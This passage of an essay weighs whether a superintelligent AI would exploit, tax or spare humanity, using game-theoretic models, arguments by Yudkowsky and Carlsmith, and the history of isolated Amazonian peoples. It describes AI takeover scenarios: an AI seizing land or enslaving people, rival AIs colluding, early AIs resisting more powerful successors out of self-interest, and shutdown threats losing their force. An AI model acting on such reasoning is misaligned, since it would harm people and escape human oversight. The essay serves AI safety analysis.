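| They cannot punish it but can move to a rival AI's territory | It would lose their future output | It is impatient, or the rivals collude |
| They can neither punish it nor leave | People it has ruined produce less for it to take later | It is impatient, or does not need what they produce |
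| It has only one chance to take from them | They produce just enough to live on until it pays in advance | It is impatient and ignores them, so they stay poor |

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they have nowhere to go, and the AI is impatient.

The first safeguard, the threat of punishment, may weaken long before an AI system is strong enough to resist it. If hospitals, banks and power grids all run on the system, switching it off could do more harm than its thefts did, so the threat would do little to deter it. A society that had kept its old skills could make that threat more credibly. This gives everyone else a reason to want some people to go on living without AI.

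### A ruler with a stake in his subjects

The third row of the table rests on an idea from the economist Mancur Olson. A ruler with a secure hold on a country has an "encompassing interest" in it, because he gains when his subjects prosper. So he taxes them instead of taking everything they have.

In Thompson's version, the AI gets *S* in the year it takes everything and only *s* in each later year, because people then have little reason to produce. If it taxes them instead, it gets *T* every year. The discount factor, δ, is the value it places today on one unit of zinc a year from now. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when:

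δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, δ must be at least 60/90, or about 0.67. Thompson expects an AI system to be patient enough, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But a system that expects its developer to replace it in six months might not be.

The result also depends on *s* staying below *T*. Suppose the AI could remove the people, put its own machines on their land and produce 60 units a year. With δ at 0.9, taxing the people would be worth 400 units and taking the land would be worth 640. A patient AI would then be more dangerous than an impatient one, because it would place more value on the later years of using the land.

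Thompson assumes that human work would still be worth taxing, and he defends this with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better at everything, its time might be better spent on hard engineering than on zinc. Eliezer Yudkowsky replies to this kind of argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. He accepts the principle and illustrates it with two countries. Working alone, one takes 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and the other, which is slower at making both, takes 50. If they divide the work and trade, they need only 25 and 45 hours.

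But the calculation holds only if the weaker country survives. Horses could still do useful work after the car arrived, but their owners sent many to the glue factory because the work no longer covered the cost of hay. Yudkowsky says that Europeans, likewise, sometimes had more to gain from taking Native Americans' land than from trading with them.

The history of the Amazon supports him. The road builders of the 1970s wanted land and had little use for the labour of the people living on it, so the state moved those people away. The rubber barons did need Indigenous workers, but killed large numbers of them anyway. Thompson could answer that the barons were impatient because the boom was over within a few decades, but their need for labour still did not protect the workers.

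Thompson accepts that his argument applies to slavery too. A patient AI might give its human slaves food, education and medical care because healthy slaves produce more, but it would have no reason to free them. He also suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient AI to pollute less, but if the AI needs nothing they have, it is hard to see what they would pay with. A discussion of *Living with AGI* raises a similar problem. The post proposes that an AI might keep a small human population as a backup in case of disaster, and a commenter replies that sealed machines would probably do the job better.

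### Would a little goodwill be enough?

If people have nothing an AI system needs, they would have to rely on its goodwill. It would give up very little by sparing them. Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that billionaires do not hand $77 to everyone who could use it. They give it to causes they care about, so the small size of the sacrifice helps only if the AI cares about people at all.

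Ecuador set aside about 3 per cent of the country as a closed zone for two small groups who could offer nothing in return, because some Ecuadorians cared what happened to them. That is a vastly larger share than the sliver of sunlight in Yudkowsky's argument. Even so, the state did not keep loggers out of the zone.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum essay, argues that AI systems would probably have at least this much goodwill, because they learn from human writing and most people would want to save a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if they could do so safely and with few resources. The essay also argues that people would benefit from being useless to AI. People mistreat farm animals and conquered peoples largely to get something from them, whereas a superintelligent AI would want nothing from humanity. People might then live very well on the resources they were given,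 but AI systems would keep nearly all of the roughly four billion galaxies that civilisation could reach, and people would have no power to change this.

Many people might not miss the galaxies. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* expects that the vast majority would probably choose to live on Earth in their physical bodies. They might mind the loss of control more. The Jarawa have doctors and a growing population, but they could not make the government close the road through their forest. Humans could live comfortably and still be unable to stop an AI system from building something they did not want.

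Humanity might also survive even if everyone alive today died. One commenter on the essay worried that an AI system in a hurry might use up the Earth's living things before it started protecting people. The essay's author replied that a stingy system could let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives. This would still preserve "the future of humanity" as the author defines it.

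Commenters also disagreed about what human history suggests. One pointed to the treatment of Indigenous peoples and asked why systems trained on human data would behave any better. Another replied that people devote some of their resources to saving endangered species, and that a similar share of an AI system's resources would be enough to keep humanity alive. Both are right about the history. Brazil has had laws and officials to protect isolated peoples for decades, but has underfunded this work.

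### Gentleness and boundaries

In the essay that describes AI as an alien that humans get to build, Carlsmith contrasts two men who sought out wild animals. Craig Foster, a filmmaker, dived every day to visit an octopus off South Africa and let her come to him. Eventually she would sit on his chest. Timothy Treadwell spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and refused to put electric fences around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed him and his girlfriend.

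Both men were gentle, but Foster was stronger than the octopus and Treadwell was weaker than the bear. Carlsmith wants people to meet AI systems with some of Foster's care because the systems may be fellow creatures. He asks of both aliens and AI systems, "do they bow back?", and does not promise that they will.

*Being nicer than Clippy*, which Carlsmith published in January 2024, describes how a gentle stronger party would act. (Clippy is an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips.) He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who fill their garages with paperclips. The neighbours may think this is a waste, but it is none of their business. For Carlsmith, being nice includes giving some weight to what others want simply because they want it, and leaving them alone within their own boundaries even when one could make better use of what they have.

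By this standard, an AI system would be safe to live beside only if it accepted that people may use their land and their lives in ways it considered worse. Good intentions would not guarantee this. A system built only to maximise happiness might replace human bodies with something that produced pleasure more efficiently. Rondon meant well and forbade his men to shoot back at the Nambikwara, but he still planned to turn them into settled citizens.

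Carlsmith allows exceptions, for example to stop parents from torturing a child or a state from committing genocide. Yudkowsky asked an interviewer to imagine aliens who practised something like factory farming, to persuade him that he would take over their world. People practise factory farming now, so a powerful AI system that accepted Carlsmith's exceptions could find grounds to intervene on Earth, as missionaries and contact teams found grounds in the suffering of the people they visited.

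Carlsmith writes that in Yudkowsky's picture, only hard power and ethics make a boundary hold. Carlsmith deliberately leaves open whether AI systems would have the ethics. His essay is therefore a good guide to what people should hope for and how they should treat weaker societies themselves, but it doesn't estimate how likely an AI system is to behave that way.

### Who would take humanity's side?

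Isolated peoples did not negotiate Brazil's no-contact policy, but they had allies inside the stronger society. FUNAI's contact specialists told their own agency that it was killing people, and prosecutors, judges, journalists and Indigenous organisations have defended the policy since. These allies could openly disagree with a president and sometimes win.

In a world run by AI systems, some of the systems would have to play that part. They would need to value people's freedom, notice when other systems threatened it, and have enough power to stop them. If they were all copies of one model, they would share its faults, so adding more copies would give little extra protection. Systems with different training might disagree more usefully, but they could also collude at people's expense, like the rivals in Thompson's model.

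*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes how allies of this kind might arise by themselves. The first AI systems as capable as people might fear that a more powerful successor would not share their aims, and might push for a pause in development until somebody knew how to build one safely. A commenter thought this unlikely and expected such systems to speed up development. If the systems did push for a pause, they would be doing so to protect themselves, and people would benefit only while both feared the same thing.

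People could also act while they still hold the power. Yudkowsky favours an international treaty to shut down the development of superintelligent AI everywhere. The forum essay also prefers a lasting pause. To the objection that humanity needs AI soon to save it from other dangers, it replies that people create nearly all of those dangers, so countries able to agree on a pause could probably control them too. This may be too optimistic, because a treaty on a few large computing centres might be easier to enforce than one on every laboratory that can make a virus. A pause would also have to last until the problem was solved, through many changes of government.

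Brazil's specialists changed their minds about contact only after watching one people after another die. Their reform came too late for many of the Panará and the Arara, but in time for groups that nobody had yet contacted. If AI harmed humanity in the same way, there would be no second group to benefit from the lesson. People would have to find humanity's allies, and test them on weaker AI systems, while people can still switch those systems off.
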